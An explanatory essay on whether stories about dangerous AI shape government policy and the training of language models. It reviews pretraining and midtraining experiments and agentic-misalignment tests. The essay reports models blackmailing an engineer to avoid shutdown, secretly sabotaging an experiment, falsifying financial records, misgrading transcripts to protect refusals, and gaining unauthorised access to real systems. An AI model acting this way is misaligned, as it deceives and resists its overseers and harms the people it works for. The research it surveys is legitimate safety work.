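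The screening and the directive are documented, but the link between them rests largely on Kaplan's account, written more than thirty years later. The directive doesn't mention the film. Officials also had other reasons to act. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had been warning about break-ins since 1967, and in the summer of 1983 a group of Milwaukee teenagers broke into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Ware had advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*, so the film's main effect may have been to bring an expert's warning to a president who had not heard it.

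The evidence from Congress is clearer. A House subcommittee played a clip from *WarGames* at a hearing in September 1983, and the House report on the computer crime law of 1984 cited the film as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into others. Lawmakers used the film to explain the problem, but they might have acted without it.

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Reagan had watched it in October and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union abolishing intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to a popular story, the White House then sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying the film had played a part, but Meyer later said there was no such telegram.

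The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan but weak evidence that it changed his policy, because he had proposed abolishing those missiles in November 1981, two years before the broadcast. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled the public before and after the broadcast and found that opinions about nuclear policy had hardly changed.

In May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, so Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, though he didn't name it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Officials in the scenario's race ending vote to continue for the same reason, but the view was common in Washington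 and Vance could easily have held it already. Two months later the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The interview shows that a scenario can reach the White House within weeks, but there is no public evidence that it changed a decision there.

### The critics' case

Some researchers think the attention these stories get is harmful. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues answered an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of a future apocalypse distracts people from exploited workers, stolen data, fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies. El Louadi made a similar complaint in 2025. Others suspect that the companies encourage the fear because rules written for superintelligence would be expensive for small competitors to follow.

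The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms, in three experiments with 10,800 people published in 2025. Headlines about AI as a threat to human existence made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People worried more about the immediate harms throughout. This is good evidence that such warnings don't distract the public. They might still distract legislators, who have limited time and can pass only a few laws.

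The worry about power has a precedent in what followed *WarGames*. Directive 145 responded to a real threat, but it went too far by giving the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting civilian computers too. Critics in Congress thought this gave a spy agency too much power, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 handed most of that work to a civilian bureau.

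Inaccurate retellings also do damage. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences in 2024 that GPT-4 had got past a CAPTCHA by hiring a human worker and pretending to be visually impaired. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), calls this account "wildly misleading", because the transcripts show how much of the exchange researchers had set up. Leaving out the researchers' role made the story more frightening and more like a film.

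### How a language model continues a story

Language models are trained on far more of these stories than any person reads. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

Developers build an AI assistant in two main stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Predicting well requires some grasp of character, because what comes next in a story depends on who is speaking and what they want. In post-training, developers adjust the model with conversations in which a character called the Assistant gives helpful answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the second stage mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model learned to imitate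 in the first. On this view, the Assistant is like a character in a story that the model is writing.

An AI model can behave badly when a situation looks unlike anything in its post-training. If a prompt describes an AI that has just discovered a plan to shut it down, the text resembles the opening of a thriller, and a likely continuation is that the AI fights back. The model can produce this continuation without any lasting wish to survive.

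Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Anthropic's training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model almost certainly drew on Bostrom's thought experiment and its many retellings. However, the opening words already implied a secret goal, and the model only had to name one. The example shows that models have learned the stories well, but not that they would act them out unprompted. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

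### Models trained on good and bad examples

Stories about dangerous AI could make AI more dangerous, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. This is the reverse of the claim that von Foerster's doomsday warning helped prevent what it predicted. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested for self-fulfilling misalignment by training otherwise similar models on different mixtures of text.

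Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The researchers pretrained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed the roughly 9 per cent of documents that discussed AI or described hostile intelligent machines. For others, they used AI to write millions of articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages in which AI systems behaved badly or well, and these made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

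The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI seeking power or survival. One scenario came from *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 has to design its successor. The model had to choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model itself.

The table gives the percentage of harmful choices on the 2,671 questions whose subjects the invented documents covered. The right-hand column gives the results after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

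| Training text | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 34 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 28 |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51 | 21 |
| Badly behaved AI added only in the last tenth | 67 | 42 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9 | 9 |
| Well-behaved AI added only in the last tenth | 6 | 14 |

Adding good examples throughout cut harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. This 36-point gap narrowed to 25 points after post-training. The gains were similar on 1,503 other questions for which nobody had written matching documents.

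The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful answer half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 per cent look more like random choice than a preference for harmful answers. Bad examples added late pushed the rate well above chance. But the model that saw bad examples throughout behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

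Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI and a third on neither, and then trained all three to reason. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly behaved alike, and both did as well as or better than the third. The three did not differ significantly in tests where they acted on their own.

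OpenAI's researchers think the documents may have made questions of good and bad conduct more prominent, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. If so, a cautionary story could be as useful for training a model as an inspiring one. But the researchers left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so their result doesn't show how the documents would affect a model that also had safety training.

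Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that later training can easily undo this kind of lesson. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about dispatchers who obey a charter of principles, even when a cheaper ship is available. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

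Moral lessons may last longer if a model is trained on them earlier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections on right and wrong to about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents. Spreading the reflections throughout pretraining changed how models ranked values and improved their choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Adding them only at the end did neither. Starting early gave an advantage on these dilemmas that grew from about 4 points to 19 when the researchers moved from a smaller model to one with three billion parameters. Even the larger model is much smaller than commercial systems, and Tice and colleagues had found that late additions worked nearly as well. Researchers have not settled when such text helps most.

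### The blackmail tests

The best-known evidence about commercial models comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which describes tests in which a Claude model handled the email of a fictional company called Summit Bridge. In the blackmail version, the emails revealed that an employee named Kyle was about to shut the AI down and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

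*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for this behaviour: training had accidentally rewarded it, it was a side effect of training for other skills, or safety training had left a gap that the model filled with habits from pretraining. The paper concludes that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had used ordinary conversations, in which the model had no email account or other tools to misuse.

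Researchers think that when a model falls back on pretraining, it treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. They cite their finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. They wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

To change those expectations, the researchers trained models on new stories in which an AI behaves well. Many of the stories dealt with ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Some described the AI's reasons and feelings as it set boundaries or coped with criticism. The researchers combined the stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants the model to have. In their best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In another comparison, adding about 12,000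 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

These results are good evidence that new stories help, but they don't show that old ones caused the harm. The higher rate under other names is consistent with the model playing a part, but the part need not have come from fiction about robots. People blackmail one another in crime novels and news reports, and the model might have been imitating a cornered employee. Another possible explanation, based on Bostrom's argument, is that blackmail was an effective way to pursue the goal in the prompt. The prompt said that shutdown would prevent the AI from achieving that goal, and blackmail could help it avoid shutdown.

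A direct test would compare two models that differed only in whether their training text included fiction about dangerous AI. The closest experiment is by Tice and colleagues, who removed discussion of AI from one model's training text. That model made harmful choices less often than the ordinary model, by 14 points after pretraining but only about 6 points after post-training. The removed text also included news and safety research, so neither difference can be attributed to fiction alone.

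News reports tended to be less cautious. The Jerusalem Post said the company argued that models may absorb science fiction's pattern of rebellion and repeat it under pressure. Finn, in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), called the result "predictable" and compared it to a failure of parenting. Readers came away with a simple explanation that blamed science fiction, and heard less about the gap in safety training that Kutasov and colleagues considered the main cause.

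### What was still going wrong in July 2026

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and the models after it were much safer, and Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests. Two months later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported new kinds of misbehaviour in models from six developers, again in simulations.

In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. It secretly made the experiment ineffective in 11 of 20 runs. In another, a company founder asked for help hiding a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

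The Claude models did worse when asked to grade transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on moral grounds. They only had to say whether the AI had followed the instruction. When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview that an honest answer would help train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong answer 85.6 per cent of the time. When they said that the wrong answer would have that effect instead, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. An option to decline the task reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

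Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted several scenarios to particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank the companies. Still, a machine that lies to protect other machines from suffering, or to obstruct mass surveillance, resembles the hero of a science fiction novel more than it resembles Skynet. Training on stories about admirable AI might encourage this, if the model learns that a good character breaks the rules for a good cause. That is speculation, since the same behaviour could come from training models to refuse harmful requests.

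Some failures have happened outside simulations. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the models might have had internet access, and disclosed those three on 30 July. A model doing a hacking exercise could break into a computer without having read about evil machines.

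### Different stories, fewer stories, or reasons

Finn wants developers to improve models' "imagination diet" with stories of robots behaving well. The results so far depend on the kind of story. Tice and colleagues also tried thousands of tales with a kindly AI in the background, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked much worse than short documents about AI systems facing serious temptation. The stories that Kutasov and colleagues used may have done better because they explained the AI's reasoning. Many of the successful documents in the earlier experiment also showed an AI considering the harmful option before rejecting it, so a model probably learns little from a character who is never tempted.

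Filtering out the old stories is a weaker option. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples brought harmful choices after post-training to 9 per cent, and removing discussion of AI as well lowered them only to 7 per cent. Filtering would also leave models ignorant of the dangers that people want them to help prevent. It makes more sense for narrow kinds of information, such as the details of how developers monitor their models.

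The third proposal is to leave the warnings in place and teach models the reasons for behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI resisted temptations like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a moral dilemma worked as well as the best of these examples.

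Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found something similar. Two models with identical later training adopted different values, depending on which documents about their principles they had been trained on first. Reasons alone are not enough, since the model in the shipping experiment could still recite a charter it no longer followed. Practice also matters. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic situations, without relying on stories, and reported improvements across dozens of tests.

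The best-supported approach is therefore to combine reasons with realistic practice, add stories about hard choices, and filter very little. Developers can do all of this while novelists continue to write warnings for people. A long novel contains perhaps 130,000 tokens, which is less than one part in three million of a 500-billion-token collection. But Kutasov and colleagues got a large improvement from 14 million tokens of new stories, about as much text as a hundred novels, by training on them separately after pretraining. A company can produce that much text in a day.
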